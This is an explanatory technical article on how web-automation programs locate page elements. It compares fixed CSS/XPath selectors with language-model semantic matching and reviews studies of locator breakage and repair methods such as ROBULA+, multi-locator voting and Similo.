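# Semantic matching versus fixed selectors in web automation, and how well each copes with different page layouts

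## How does a program find a button on a web page?

Web automation is the use of software to open web pages, click links and buttons, fill in forms and read the results. Software companies use it to test their own sites, and many organisations use it for routine work on sites they don't own. Some programs only show a person where to click. In every case the program must first pick out one element, which is an item in the page's code such as a link, a button, a text box or a container that holds other items. *Mapping natural language commands to web elements* (Pasupat, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) collected 1,835 home pages of popular websites and found an average of 1,051 elements per page.

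Scripts have traditionally found the right element with a selector, an expression that identifies elements by their tag, attributes or position in the page's code. Language models made another method, semantic matching, practical. The program keeps the step in plain words, e.g. "open the account settings", and a model chooses the element on the current page whose meaning best fits those words. A selector works as long as the code it refers to stays the same, whereas semantic matching needs the page to keep an element that a reader would recognise as the right one to click. A site's owner can change the code without making the element harder to recognise, and vice versa.

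### Four views of one page

A web page reaches the browser as text written in HTML, the markup language of the web. A link in that text might look like this:

```html
<a id="settings-link" href="/account">Settings</a>
```

The `a` in angle brackets is a tag that marks the element as a link. The opening tag contains attributes, which are name-value pairs. Here, `href` holds the address the link leads to, and `id` holds a name the developer has given to this one element. The visitor sees only the word between the tags.

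The browser then parses the text and builds the document object model, or DOM. MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)*, part of a reference site for web developers, describes it as a logical tree that programs can read and change. An element nested inside another in the HTML becomes its child in the tree. Automation tools search the DOM rather than the HTML that the server sent. The two may differ by the time of a click, because scripts on the page can add, change and remove elements after it loads.

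MDN's *Populating the page* explains that the browser combines the DOM with the page's style rules, works out the size and position of each visible element, and paints the result as the pixels the visitor sees. The browser leaves out any element whose style is `display: none`. A screenshot records only those pixels, so it contains no tags or ids, and a button in it is a patch of colour with a word on it.

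The browser also builds the accessibility tree from the DOM, and this tree serves screen readers (programs that read a page aloud to people who cannot see it). MDN's *Accessibility tree* lists four properties that each entry can have: a name, a description, a role such as "button" or "link", and a state such as "collapsed". A link takes its name from its text. For a button with the text "Post Comment", Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* lists the role "button", the name "Post Comment" and the state "focusable", meaning that a keyboard user can move to it. The tree is smaller than the DOM because much of the information in the DOM matters only for visual presentation, as *The Accessibility Tree* by Boxhall, Gash and Kearney notes.

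That makes the accessibility tree a convenient summary for a language model too, though its quality depends on the site's developers. If a text box has no label in the code, it has no useful name in the tree, even when a clear caption is printed beside it. Pasupat and colleagues found many pages with such text boxes. Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent that OpenAI has since withdrawn, read the roles and labels that support screen readers, so OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* recommended that site owners add descriptive ones to buttons, menus and forms. Other agents combine several views of a page. According to SitePoint, most production agents use screenshot analysis together with the DOM and the accessibility tree.

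### One step on two layouts

A made-up example makes the differences concrete. The step is "open the account settings". On layout A, the target element (the one that the step is meant to act on) is the third link in a menu across the top of the page:

```html
<body>
  <nav>
    <a href="/orders">Orders</a>
    <a href="/messages">Messages</a>
    <a id="settings-link" href="/account">Settings</a>
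  </nav>
</body>
```

On layout B the same function sits behind the user's picture. Clicking the picture opens a small menu, and the target is a button in that menu with the label "Preferences":

```html
<body>
  <header>
    <button aria-expanded="false">
      <img src="/photo.jpg" alt="Your profile">
    </button>
    <div hidden>
      <button>Preferences</button>
      <button>Sign out</button>
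    </div>
  </header>
</body>
```

The `alt` attribute gives the picture a text alternative, which becomes the first button's name in the accessibility tree. The `hidden` attribute keeps the menu off the screen until a script removes the attribute. Until then, the target is in the code, but neither a sighted visitor nor a screen reader can reach it.

| View | Target on layout A | Target on layout B, menu closed | Target on layout B, menu open |
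|---|---|---|---|
| HTML source | link with the text "Settings" | button with the text "Preferences" in a hidden container | the same text as before |
| DOM | the same link | the same button in a hidden container | the same button; the container is no longer hidden |
| Accessibility tree | link, "Settings" | no entry | button, "Preferences" |
| Screenshot | the word "Settings" in the top menu | nothing | the word "Preferences" near the picture |

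A script that has to return to an element later must store a locator, which is the information it uses to find that element. A locator may be a selector, a visible label or a set of properties. Selenium's *Locator strategies* lists eight traditional kinds supported by Selenium, a long-established tool for controlling browsers. They include the id, the CSS selector and the visible text of a link. Three locators for layout A show how much the choice matters.

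The first is written in XPath, a language that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, published for addressing parts of a document. It works on the DOM of an HTML page as well:

```
/html/body/nav/a[3]
```

An absolute path gives the route to an element from the root of the document. For example, `/html/body/nav/a[3]` goes from the root into the `html` element that encloses the whole page, then into `body`, then into `nav`, and selects the third link there. Counting starts at 1, and the path identifies the link only by its position. People sometimes misread the notation, and W3C's *XPath* (1999) includes a warning about this. The expression `//a[3]` selects every link that is the third link within its own parent, not just the third link on the page, so a page with two long menus would yield two results.

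The second locator is a CSS selector. CSS is the language in which designers write a page's style rules, and its selectors determine which elements a rule applies to. CSS Working Group's *Selectors Level 4* defines a selector as a test that an element either passes or fails. The test may concern the tag, an attribute, the position among neighbouring elements, or the id, for which the sign is `#`:

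```
#settings-link
```

A program can find a link by its id, such as `settings-link`, regardless of the link's position or text. Selenium's *Tips on working with locators* recommends ids when they are unique and predictable, and a well-written CSS selector when they are not.

The third is a locator by role and visible name, in the notation of Playwright, a browser-automation tool used mainly for testing:

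```
page.getByRole('link', { name: 'Settings' })
```

A program can find an element by its role and name, using an expression that means "on this page, take the link called Settings." The expression uses the same properties as the accessibility tree. Playwright's *Locators* recommends this form because it is close to how users and assistive technology perceive a page. Flavio Copes' *Locate elements by role* explains that visitors look for a button with certain words on it, not for a style class. The expression is still fixed, however, because it contains the word "Settings" and does not match a link called "Preferences".

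Any of these expressions can match no element or several. The bare CSS selector `button`, for example, matches all three buttons on layout B even while two of them are invisible, because ordinary CSS selectors also match hidden elements, according to Playwright's *Other locators*. If a click could apply to more than one element, Playwright stops with an error instead of clicking the first one.

For semantic matching, the program stores the step itself and presents it to a model together with a candidate list, the elements on offer as possible matches. For layout A the request could read:

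```
Step: open the account settings.
Choose the element to click. If none fits, answer "none".

1  link    "Orders"
2  link    "Messages"
3  link    "Settings"
```

On layout B, the first line stays the same but the list changes. While the menu is closed, the list contains only the "Your profile" button. A sensible answer is to click that button, read the page again, and then choose "Preferences" from the longer list. The program has to discover for itself that the one written step now takes two clicks.

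Researchers call matching words to an element "grounding". Pasupat and colleagues defined the task as selecting the one element on a page that a command describes. They gathered 51,663 commands from paid online workers and examined 200 of them closely. In 15.5% the worker had paraphrased the element's text, as with "click sign in" for a link that read "Login". In another 18% the worker had stated a goal or asked a question, as with "change language" for a box that showed the word "English". These shares probably overstate how indirect ordinary instructions are, because the researchers paid a bonus for avoiding the element's exact wording. Literal wording would not be enough to identify the element either, because on average a command shared at least one significant word with 5.9 elements on its page.

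The command "Open the account settings" is easy to match on layout A, where the target contains the word "settings". On layout B, the target is labeled "Preferences", which shares no word with the command, so a plain text search would find nothing. The model has to connect the two using what it has learned about language and websites.

### What the program is for

Software testing is the oldest of the three main uses. A test script goes through a site as a customer would, e.g. by logging in and changing a password, and reports whether each step worked. W3C's *WebDriver* (2013), a draft standard for controlling a browser from another program, describes its interface as "primarily designed to support automated testing of web apps". Testers usually work with the people who write the page, so they can ask for a stable id. A test that clicks the wrong element may report a fault that doesn't exist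 or miss a real one.

In the second use, the program carries out a task for somebody, often on a site run by someone else. Today this is done by web agents, in which a language model chooses and performs the actions. *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) names Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome among the examples. Products come and go quickly. OpenAI closed its Atlas browser after ten months (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*), and MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) adds that some of its agent features were to move to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The use is still spreading. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (November 2026) introduces agents that operate healthcare software. A wrong match here has direct effects, because the program may send, buy or delete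 something before anyone notices.

With guidance, the user does the clicking. For example, PageGuide, a browser extension built by Nguyen and colleagues, numbers every visible or interactive element and passes the list to a language model, which returns one instruction at a time with the number of the relevant element. The extension then highlights that element with a pulsing effect and shows the instruction beside it. After the user confirms the action, the extension reads the DOM again and prepares the next step. On layout B, it would highlight the picture first, and "Preferences" only after the menu was open.

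Nguyen and colleagues tested the extension with 92 people, who had to judge whether answers and completed tasks were correct. When the supporting evidence was highlighted on the page, they judged correctly 77% of the time and took 67 seconds on average, compared with 65% and 73 seconds without highlighting. These figures measure how well people check results, not how often the extension finds the right match, but they suggest that showing people the place on the page is useful in itself. Highlighting the wrong element can mislead users, since those who need guidance may struggle to recognise the mistake.

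### Three demands of rising difficulty

A locator should at least keep working after a small edit to the same page, but each of these three fails after a different kind of edit. If the owner of layout A inserts a "Help" link after "Orders", the third link becomes "Messages" and the XPath selects it without an error, while the id-based CSS selector and the role-and-name locator still find "Settings". If the owner instead changes the label from "Settings" to "Preferences", the role-and-name locator finds nothing, but the other two still work. If a developer renames the id, only the CSS selector fails.

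A redesign of the same site is harder. Suppose the company replaces layout A with layout B. Layout B has no `nav` element, no id `settings-link` and no link called "Settings", so all three locators fail. The instruction "open the account settings" still describes what the user wants. If the program kept a record of the old element's text, address and neighbours, it can also search the new page for the element that most resembles it. The record is of little help here, because the new target is a button with a different label and no address, but it could be enough if a redesign kept the label or the address.

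If layout B belongs to another company's site, the program has no record of a working locator for it. Somebody would have to inspect the page and write one, such as `/html/body/header/div/button[1]`, and do the same for each further site. An instruction in words can, in principle, be reused without rewriting. Pasupat and colleagues wrote that commands in natural language are less brittle than selectors and "could generalize across different websites". They tested this on pages that did not appear in the training data, but the test was limited because each command called for only a single element on a home page. Changing an account setting on an unfamiliar site usually takes several steps, and a wrong choice at any of them can leave the program on a page that doesn't contain the right element.

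## Why do selectors break, and how often?

A selector depends on details of a page's code that visitors never see, and developers often change those details without considering the scripts that rely on them. Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* that even a change too small to notice on screen can involve large changes in the DOM. These changes affect tests, crawlers (programs that collect pages in bulk) and office automation.

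### Which changes break which selectors

De Luca, Fasolino and Tramontana (2024), in *Investigating the robustness of locators in template-based Web application testing*, distinguish eleven kinds of change to a page, such as a new attribute value, different text or an element that moves. They also record whether each change happens in the target itself, its parent, a more distant ancestor, a sibling or the template that produces the page. The location matters because a selector can break even when its target stays the same.

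The table below shows how seven changes to layout A, made one at a time, affect each of the three locators introduced earlier.

| Change to layout A | `/html/body/nav/a[3]` | `#settings-link` | Link called "Settings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The id becomes `account-link` | right element | nothing | right element |
| Class names change | right element | right element | right element |
| Each link moves into a list item | nothing | right element | right element |
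| "Settings" moves to first place | wrong element ("Messages") | right element | right element |
| The link becomes a button with the same id and text | nothing | right element | nothing |
| The label becomes "Einstellungen" (German) | right element | right element | nothing |
| A second "Settings" link appears at the foot of the page | right element | right element | two matches, so Playwright stops |

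Developers rename ids for many reasons, and changing a single capital letter is enough to break a selector. In *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, Hammoudi (2016) describes a test of PHPFusion, a system for managing websites, that could no longer find a text box after its id changed from `user_name` to `AdminUsername` between two minor versions. Some developers add an attribute called `data-testid` just to give tests something stable to refer to, but in *Who's to Blame?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found sites that had changed these attributes, and others that had altered or removed ids.

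Software often generates ids and class names, so they can change without anyone deciding to rename them. Leotta, Clerissi and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the Maintainability of Selenium WebDriver Test Suites Employing Different Locators*, warn about tools that number the elements `id1`, `id2` and so on. If the numbers follow the order of the page, inserting one element renumbers all the later ones, and the old id then belongs to a neighbour. Generated class names usually come from a build tool, a program that turns the developers' source files into the files a browser loads. Many build tools add a short code to each class name, as in `link-x7f3q`, so that styles from different parts of a site don't clash. The code can change when a developer edits the styles or updates the tool. A script that looked for `.link-x7f3q` would then find nothing, but the three locators in the table would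 all still work because none of them uses a class.

Extra containers mainly affect paths. Developers add them to align or style a group of elements, often without visibly changing the content. If a developer wraps each link in layout A in a list item, the links are no longer directly inside `nav`, so the absolute path matches nothing. Changing the order of the links, like inserting the "Help" link in the earlier example, makes the path lead to the wrong link.

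Changing an element from a link to a button can break two of the locators. The path counts only links, and the role-and-name locator looks only for links, so neither finds the button. If layout A had a fourth link after "Settings", the path would select that link instead. Zoom's home page changed in this way between September 2022 and January 2023, when its "Join" button went from a link to a `button` element in the code (Kluge and Stocco, 2025, *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications*).

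New wording breaks only the locators that depend on wording. Leotta and colleagues show that a script that looks for a link called "Login" fails when the owner changes the text to "Login Now!". Translation has the same effect, and it can happen without an edit to the site if the server chooses the language by the visitor's location. De Luca and colleagues add that a text-based locator can fail when the same text appears elsewhere on the page, as in the last row of the table.

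At least one locator still works in each row, which is why some tools store several for the same element. But a redesign makes many of these changes at once and can break all the locators, as the move to layout B did.

A script can also fail on a site that nobody has edited. *Robust Test Automation Using Contextual Clues* (Yandrapally, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2014) reports attributes on a Skype web page that existed in Firefox and Internet Explorer but not in Chrome, so a selector recorded in one browser could fail in another. Timing can also make a script fail. Zhang and colleagues describe a form on the travel site Agoda with a separate list of ages for each child. A script trying to select "7 years old" for the second child may find that entry in the first child's list, which is still briefly in the DOM, and then fail because the entry is gone by the time it clicks.

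### Finding nothing and finding the wrong element

When a selector matches nothing, the script normally stops with an error that shows which step failed. Somebody then has to open the new page, find the element and write a new selector. When a selector matches the wrong element, the script continues, and the mistake may not be noticed until several steps later, if at all.

Kluge and Stocco illustrate the second kind of failure with a selector from the 2022 version of the Zoom page:

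```
#black-topbar > div > ul > li:nth-child(2) > a
```

The `>` sign means "directly inside". The selector starts from the element with the id `black-topbar`, goes down to a list and selects the link in its second item. In September 2022, that link started a call to Zoom's phone number. Four months later, after the redesign, the same selector returned the "Support" button. A test that used it would not fail at this step, so a developer would have to trace a later error back to this selector.

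Yandrapally and colleagues describe a similar case on the Skype website, which displayed call rates for its three most popular destinations, each with a "View rates" link. A recording tool stored the United Kingdom's link as a path to the third destination in the list. When the researchers simulated a small change that showed four destinations in a different order, the script opened the rates for China. A site can generate such a list from its usage statistics, so this could happen without anyone editing the page's code. Checking the link's text before clicking wouldn't have helped, because all the links had the same text. The test did check that the next page contained the words "Rates to United Kingdom", and that check would have failed.

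The Zoom and Skype selectors both start from an id and then count elements. The id locates the right part of the page, but the count is correct only while the order of the elements stays the same. A selector that consists of a single unique id is less likely to match the wrong element, because if the id disappears, the selector usually matches nothing. The exception is an id that passes to another element, as can happen with numbered ids.

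Hammoudi gives an example in which a wrong match changes what a user submits. A form for registering a car on a university campus has a text box for the name, followed by fields that include radio buttons for "Male" and "Female". The test identifies the "Male" button by its number among the fields. If the developer removes the text box, the number of each later field drops by one, and the test selects "Female" instead. The test stops only when it checks for a missing-name warning that no longer appears. A script that fills in real forms may have no such check and would then submit the wrong answer.

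### How often selectors break

Hammoudi's thesis is the standard source on the causes of breakage. Part of it also appeared as a conference paper with Gregg Rothermel and Paolo Tonella. Hammoudi followed eight open-source web applications through 453 versions. She recorded tests for the first version of each with Selenium IDE, which turns a person's clicks and typing into a script. She then ran the tests on the next version, noted every cause of breakage, repaired the tests, added new ones for new functions, and moved on to the version after that.

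This produced 1,065 breakages, and locators accounted for 784 of them, or 73.6%. Most of the others involved values, such as an option that had disappeared from a list or a password that no longer met the rules. Pop-up boxes, page reloads and session time limits made up the rest. The locator breakages divide as follows:

| What the locator relied on | Breakages | Share of all 1,065 |
|---|---|---|
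| An attribute, such as an id, a class or a link address | 474 | 44.5% |
| The route through the DOM | 131 | 12.3% |
| A number among similar elements | 116 | 10.9% |
| Visible text | 63 | 5.9% |

A large share in this table may only mean that the tests used many locators of that kind, so the table should not be read as a ranking of fragility. One locator can also count several times. If it combines an attribute, a route and a number, and all three become outdated, Hammoudi records three breakages. The third row includes cases like the "Female" button, so the total mixes locators that found nothing with locators that found the wrong element.

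The 784 breakages over 453 versions give a rough rate of about 1.7 per version, in test suites that had grown to between 36 and 57 tests by the end. That is a modest number of repairs for each version, but they add up when a site changes every week. The applications date from 2016 or earlier, and one person wrote all the tests.

*ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from projects that use Playwright or Cypress, another popular testing tool. The researchers searched the histories of 359 open-source projects for places where a developer had replaced one locator with another, and found 9,572 such changes in 211 of the projects. Developers sometimes replace a working locator as a precaution, so to identify actual breaks, the researchers ran each test with the new locator, then put the old one back into the same version of the application and ran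 the test again. They counted a break only if the test passed the first time and failed the second.

Confirming a break requires a working copy of the application at each point in its history. The researchers tried to run the ten projects with the most locator changes and succeeded with four. In those four, they could check 580 changes and confirmed 449 breaks (77%). More than half of the breaks came from one project, angular-slickgrid, where 258 of 270 changes were breaks. In the other three projects combined, 191 of 310 changes (62%) were breaks.

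The 77% may not hold for all 9,572 changes, because it depends heavily on one project and the four projects were among those with the most changes. The method also misses some wrong matches, because it counts a change as harmless if the old locator selects a different element and the test still passes. The study starts from locators that developers replaced, so it doesn't measure how many others kept working for years.

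In both studies, the researchers had access to each application's code. Zhang and colleagues worked with live commercial sites, which is closer to automating a site one doesn't own. They started with Mind2Web, a dataset that records every click and entry people made while carrying out tasks on popular websites. The researchers turned the recorded steps into Selenium scripts, using the best available locator for each step from a ranked list with ids at the top and absolute paths at the bottom. They then took the longest script for each of 120 sites.

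The recordings dated from mid-2023. When the researchers ran the 120 scripts in late 2024, all of them failed. They repaired each script until it passed at least twice, then ran all 120 again about six months later, and 98 (82%) failed.

In the first round, the choice of locator contributed to 99 of the 120 failures, but 42 scripts also contained outdated inputs, such as fixed dates, and 30 no longer matched the steps that the site required. One script could have several of these problems. In the second round, the researchers attributed 50 failures to small page changes that seemed to be side effects of other work, which was the most common cause, and another 24 to the choice of locator.

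The results also describe whole scripts rather than single selectors, and a script fails if any one of its steps fails. If each selector independently has a 90% chance of surviving for six months, a ten-step script has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of running to the end. The researchers made failure more likely by choosing the longest task on each site. Their study is good evidence that a long script on a busy commercial site will need repairs within months, but most of the individual selectors may still have worked.

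### What a repair costs

Leotta and colleagues measured repair time at an Italian company that makes software for managing online courses. Together with a tester from the company, they wrote 25 tests for one part of the product and prepared four versions of them that differed only in their locators. Then a new release came out. It changed the layout and structure of the pages but not what the tests had to do, and all 25 tests failed in all four versions. Two testers repaired them together:

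| Locators in the tests | Lines changed, out of 131 that find elements | Repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Ids | 9 | 43 minutes |
| Ids, with visible text for links | 8 | 36 minutes |
| Absolute XPaths | 96 | 183 minutes |
| Absolute XPaths, with visible text for links | 86 | 135 minutes |

The repair took 36 minutes with the best version and 183 minutes with the worst. It took 43 minutes with ids alone and about four times as long with absolute XPaths alone. The ids in this product were automatically generated, which suggests that generated ids can be useful if the tool keeps most of them unchanged between releases.

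In the first row, no test ran successfully, although only 9 of the 131 lines (about 7%) needed a change. Tests tend to pass through the same few pages, so one broken locator on a page such as the login form can stop them all. The tests also shared the code that described each page, so a single repair often fixed several tests, and the first few tests took much longer to repair than the later ones.

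The experiment covered one release of one product, and the same two people made all four repairs. They left a week between repairs to reduce the effect of practice, but it probably still had some influence. The XPaths tested were also absolute paths, the kind most exposed to layout changes. Leotta and colleagues note that an XPath based on an element's id would have been equivalent to using the id itself.

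### Why a selector rarely works on a second site

Developers choose their own ids, which only have to be unique within a page. No web standard requires a link to the account settings to have the id `settings-link` or to be the third link in a menu. A selector written for layout A could even do harm on another site, because `/html/body/nav/a[3]` selects the third link directly inside a top-level `nav` element, whatever that link does.

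A few selectors do work across sites. The selector `input[type="password"]` finds the password box on most login pages, because HTML has a special input type for passwords and browsers hide what the user types in it. A locator for a button labelled "Log in" also works on some other sites, but not on those that label it "Sign in". Most website functions have no special HTML type and no standard label.

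The same problem arose early in web data extraction, which collects information such as prices or addresses from web pages. Researchers in that field call a set of extraction rules for one source a wrapper. Writing wrappers by hand was slow, so in the 1990s they developed wrapper induction, in which a program learns the rules from examples. A person marks the wanted values on a few pages of a site, and the program looks for a rule that picks out all the marked values and nothing else. The rule is often based on the code just before and after each value.

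Wrapper induction works because many sites produce their pages from templates. De Luca and colleagues describe a template as fixed code with places where the site inserts data. A shop's product pages may all come from one template, so a rule learned from five of them can extract the price from thousands of others. The person has to mark new examples for another shop, because it uses a different template, and for the first shop if it replaces its template.

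Learning the rules from examples makes each site cheaper to set up, but somebody still has to prepare and maintain every site separately.

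## Can better locators solve the problem without a language model?

Many selectors break because they depend on parts of the page that have little to do with the target. Researchers in software testing have worked for more than a decade on locators that avoid this. Some methods generate selectors with fewer of these dependencies. Others store a longer description of the element and search the new page for the closest match.

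### Selectors that depend on less

ROBULA, short for "robust locator algorithm", writes an XPath automatically. Leotta, Stocco and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Web Test Cases Aging by means of Robust XPath Locators*, designed it to begin with the most general expression possible and add detail only until the expression matches the target and nothing else. Their example is a table of personal details with three rows, for a name, a surname and a mobile number. The target is the cell that contains the number:

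```html
<td title="mobile">123456789</td>
```

The algorithm needs three expressions to reach it:

| Expression | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `//*` | every element on the page |
| `//td` | all six cells of the table |
| `//td[@title="mobile"]` | only the target |

After each refinement, the algorithm checks which elements on the page the expression matches. It stops if the expression matches only the target, keeps the expression for further refinement if it also matches other elements, and discards it if it misses the target. The algorithm tries attributes before positions, because an attribute value is often a meaningful name, whereas a position depends on the structure of the page. It adds a parent element last, to keep the expression short. In the worst case, the result is another absolute path.

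If a developer adds a row for gender above the phone number, the absolute path `/html/body/table/tr[3]/td[2]` selects the gender, but `//td[@title="mobile"]` still selects the phone number.

In *ROBULA / ROBULA+*, Leotta, Stocco and colleagues describe five additions in a later version, ROBULA+. It ranks attributes by how likely they are to survive and ignores those known to change often. It can also use visible text, combine several attributes of one element, and leave the tag open, so a selector need not break when a link becomes a button. For the phone number it produces `//*[contains(text(),'123456789')]`, which matches any element whose text contains those digits. This selector is short and unique, and it survives the new row too, but it would fail as soon as the test entered a different number.

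Two experiments measured how often such selectors break. In *Using Multi-Locators to Increase the Robustness of Web Test Cases*, Leotta, Stocco and colleagues (2015) tested selectors for 675 elements from six open-source applications, across releases between eight months and almost five years apart. In *Similarity-based Web Element Localization for Robust Test Automation*, Nass, Alégroth and colleagues (2023) tested the same five kinds of XPath on 801 elements from the home pages of 48 popular websites, across versions one to five years apart.

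| Kind of XPath | Broken, open-source applications | Broken, popular home pages |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute path | 67% | 83% |
| Path from the nearest id | 49% | 59% |
| Montoto (an earlier algorithm that uses text and attributes) | 22% | 47% |
| Selenium IDE | 16% | 51% |
| ROBULA+ | 12% | 39% |

ROBULA+ performed best in both experiments, but its locators broke more than three times as often on the popular home pages. The time between versions was similar, so the likelier explanation is that large commercial sites rebuild their home pages more thoroughly than volunteers rebuild an address book. Its lead over other tools also varies: Leotta, Stocco and Ricca (2016), in *Robula+*, report 63% fewer broken locators than with Selenium IDE, whereas the table shows a reduction of about a quarter in both columns.

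ROBULA+ applies the same ranking of attributes to every site, although one company may keep its ids for years while another regenerates them every week. In *Sidereal*, Leotta, Ricca and Tonella (2021) therefore had their tool use an application's earlier versions to learn which properties tend to change in it. On 611 locators from six applications, the tool left 55% fewer broken than ROBULA+. It needs a history of the site, which a company has for its own product but an outsider usually has to collect.

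### Roles, labels and visible text

A locator can also rely on what the visitor sees instead of most of the page's code. Playwright's role-and-name locators do this, as do locators that find a text box by its label. Like the "Settings" locator for layout A, they keep working after most changes to the code but break if the wording or role changes.

Break rates for these newer locators are hard to find, but there are figures for similar ones. In six test suites that Leotta and colleagues had studied earlier, about 20% of link-text locators broke between one release and the next. The rate was about the same for CSS selectors and the `name` attribute, 67% for XPaths, and below 1% for ids. Kluge and Stocco put the success rate of locators that combine tag and visible text at about 82%. That combination is similar to a role and a name, but somewhat more fragile, because elements with different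 tags can have the same role.

Despite the figure for ids, the testers could not rely on them alone. They used ids and other simple locators wherever they could, but still needed an XPath for 177 of the 487 elements (36%). The researchers could also install and inspect these applications, whereas on the live commercial sites in Zhang and colleagues' study, ids changed or disappeared like everything else.

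Locating elements by their visible wording is therefore a good default for a tester, and its failures tend to be obvious because the locator matches either no element or two. A substantial share of locators still needs repair after a release.

### Several locators with a vote

Different locators fail after different changes, so a program can store several for the same element and let them vote. Leotta and colleagues call this a multi-locator. Each of the five kinds of XPath in the table above gets a weight between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that it is right. A locator may vote only if it matches exactly one element on the new page. The total for an element is

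$$v = 1 - (1-w_1)(1-w_2)\cdots$$

where the *w*'s are the weights of the locators that chose it. If the locators failed independently, this would be the probability that at least one of those voting for the element was right.

In the phone number example, the weights decide which element wins. After the developer adds the gender row, the three locators that contain `tr[3]` select the gender, while the two that use the text of the cell select the number. With a weight of 0.5 for every locator, the gender wins by 0.875 to 0.75. Leotta and colleagues instead give the absolute path a weight of 0.25, the path from an id 0.5, and the three more sophisticated locators 0.9 each, and the number wins by 0.99 to 0.9625. The margin is narrow because the formula treats the three losing votes as independent evidence, although they all contain the same mistake.

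With weights learned from the other applications, the vote failed for 55 of the 675 elements (8%), compared with 78 (12%) for ROBULA+ alone. It returned nothing in 30 of those 55 cases and the wrong element in 25. The extra searches slowed the tests by at most 4%.

After a successful vote, the program can also replace the locators that missed the winning element with new ones that point to it. This is an early form of self-healing, the automatic replacement of a locator that has stopped working. Of 914 replacements, 848 (93%) were correct. The other 66 pointed to a wrong element, and seven of those had replaced a locator that still worked.

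Voting cannot help when every stored locator is broken. Nass and colleagues calculated that even a perfect vote, one that always picked the right locator if there was one, would have failed for 214 (27%) of the 801 elements on popular home pages.

### Similo: comparing descriptions

An XPath that requires a certain id and a certain text finds nothing if either has changed, even when everything else about the element is the same. Similo, the method that Nass and colleagues propose, gives credit for partial agreement. While the old page still works, it records 14 properties of the target. On the new page it compares every visible element with that record and adds up the similarities:

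$$\text{score}(T, C) = \sum_{i=1}^{14} w_i \cdot \text{similarity}(T_i, C_i)$$

Here *T* is the recorded target, *C* is an element on the new page, and each similarity ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The locator selects the element with the highest score.

| Property | Weight | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 1.5 | identical or not |
| `name` attribute | 1.5 | identical or not |
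| Id | 1.5 | identical or not |
| Visible text | 1.5 | edit distance |
| Text of neighbouring elements | 1.5 | share of words in common |
| Class | 0.5 | edit distance |
| Link address | 0.5 | edit distance |
| Text alternative of an image | 0.5 | edit distance |
| Absolute XPath | 0.5 | edit distance |
| XPath from the nearest id | 0.5 | edit distance |
| Whether the code marks it as a button | 0.5 | identical or not |
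| Position on the page | 0.5 | distance, with no credit beyond 100 pixels |
| Area | 0.5 | difference in size |
| Shape (width divided by height) | 0.5 | difference in ratio |

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Similo converts this distance to a similarity score, so a class name with two changed letters still gets most of the half point available for a class match. The maximum total score is 12.

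Nass and colleagues gave a weight of 1.5 to each property that an earlier study had found to be stable or distinctive, and 0.5 to the rest. They say that better weights probably exist.

Even so, Similo failed for only 91 of the 801 elements (11%), less than half as many as a perfect vote among five XPaths. Finding an element took about 4 milliseconds. The researchers counted a result as correct if it was the target or the element directly above or below it in the DOM, such as the text inside a target button. They applied the same tolerance to the XPaths.

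### "Join" and "Home & Garden"

Similo can pick the wrong element when that element matches the record on enough minor points. Kluge and Stocco found that when the "Join" link on Zoom's home page became a button, Similo instead chose "Sign Up Free", which was still a link.

The weights explain how this can happen. The real "Join" button gets none of the 1.5 points for its tag, while "Sign Up Free" gets them all. If the text "Join" is unchanged, the real button gets 1.5 points for it and "Sign Up Free" gets very little. These two properties roughly cancel out, so the match depends on the others. Kluge and Stocco list shape, position, neighbouring text and XPath as the other similarities between "Sign Up Free" and the old link, and together these are worth up to 3.5 points. The real button also loses more than 1.5 points from the changed tag, because the tag is part of both XPaths. A person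 looking for "Join" would hardly consider the tag, which is invisible, and would not accept "Sign Up Free" just because it was in the right place.

A second example comes from the shopping site AliExpress, where the category "Home & Garden" had become "Home". Similo chose "Home Improvement" instead. Nass and colleagues reconstructed the mistake with four properties of equal weight:

| Property | "Home Improvement" (chosen) | "Home" (correct) |
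|---|---|---|
| Tag | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Visible text | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Absolute XPath | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| XPath from the nearest id | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Total | 3.21 | 3.12 |

Edit distance counts the character changes needed to turn one string into another. Because "Home" is so short, turning "Home & Garden" into it takes nine deletions, a count that contains no information about what the categories mean. Different weights could correct the "Join" error, but edit distance would still not be a good measure of meaning.

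### Four months or five years

The 11% failure rate depends heavily on the gap between versions. A company that runs its tests every night never has to match elements across five years of changes at once, because the program can update its record after each successful run. To test more realistic intervals, Kluge and Stocco followed 933 elements on 30 popular home pages through 16 versions spaced four months apart. Matching the elements by hand took three months and produced 10,376 pairs of old and new elements.

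After four months, the absolute XPath had broken in about 45% of the pairs. In 2,012 pairs (19%), the id and the XPath starting from an id had also failed, so a script would need help with them. The researchers counted only an exact match as correct, both for these pairs and for the 510 broken locators in the older collection, where the versions are 12 to 60 months apart.

| Method | Four months apart (2,012) | 12 to 60 months apart (510) |
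|---|---|---|
| Original Similo | 95.8% | 79.6% |
| Hybrid, tuned on the longer intervals | 96.4% | 86.8% |
| Hybrid, tuned on the four-month intervals | 98.8% | 83.1% |

The original Similo made 86 mistakes in the first column and 104 in the second, which covers only a quarter as many elements. The 79.6% is also lower than the 89% in the original study. This is partly because it leaves out the easy elements whose locators still worked, and partly because a neighbour in the DOM no longer counts as correct.

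For the tuned versions, Kluge and Stocco used a genetic algorithm, a search that generates many sets of weights, keeps the most successful and varies them again. They also added properties, including the `aria-label` attribute, which gives an element a name for screen readers. In the set tuned on four-month intervals, visible text has a weight of 2.80 and the tag only 0.80, so an unchanged "Join" would far outweigh the change from link to button. The search gave the absolute XPath a weight of 0.10 and dropped the class.

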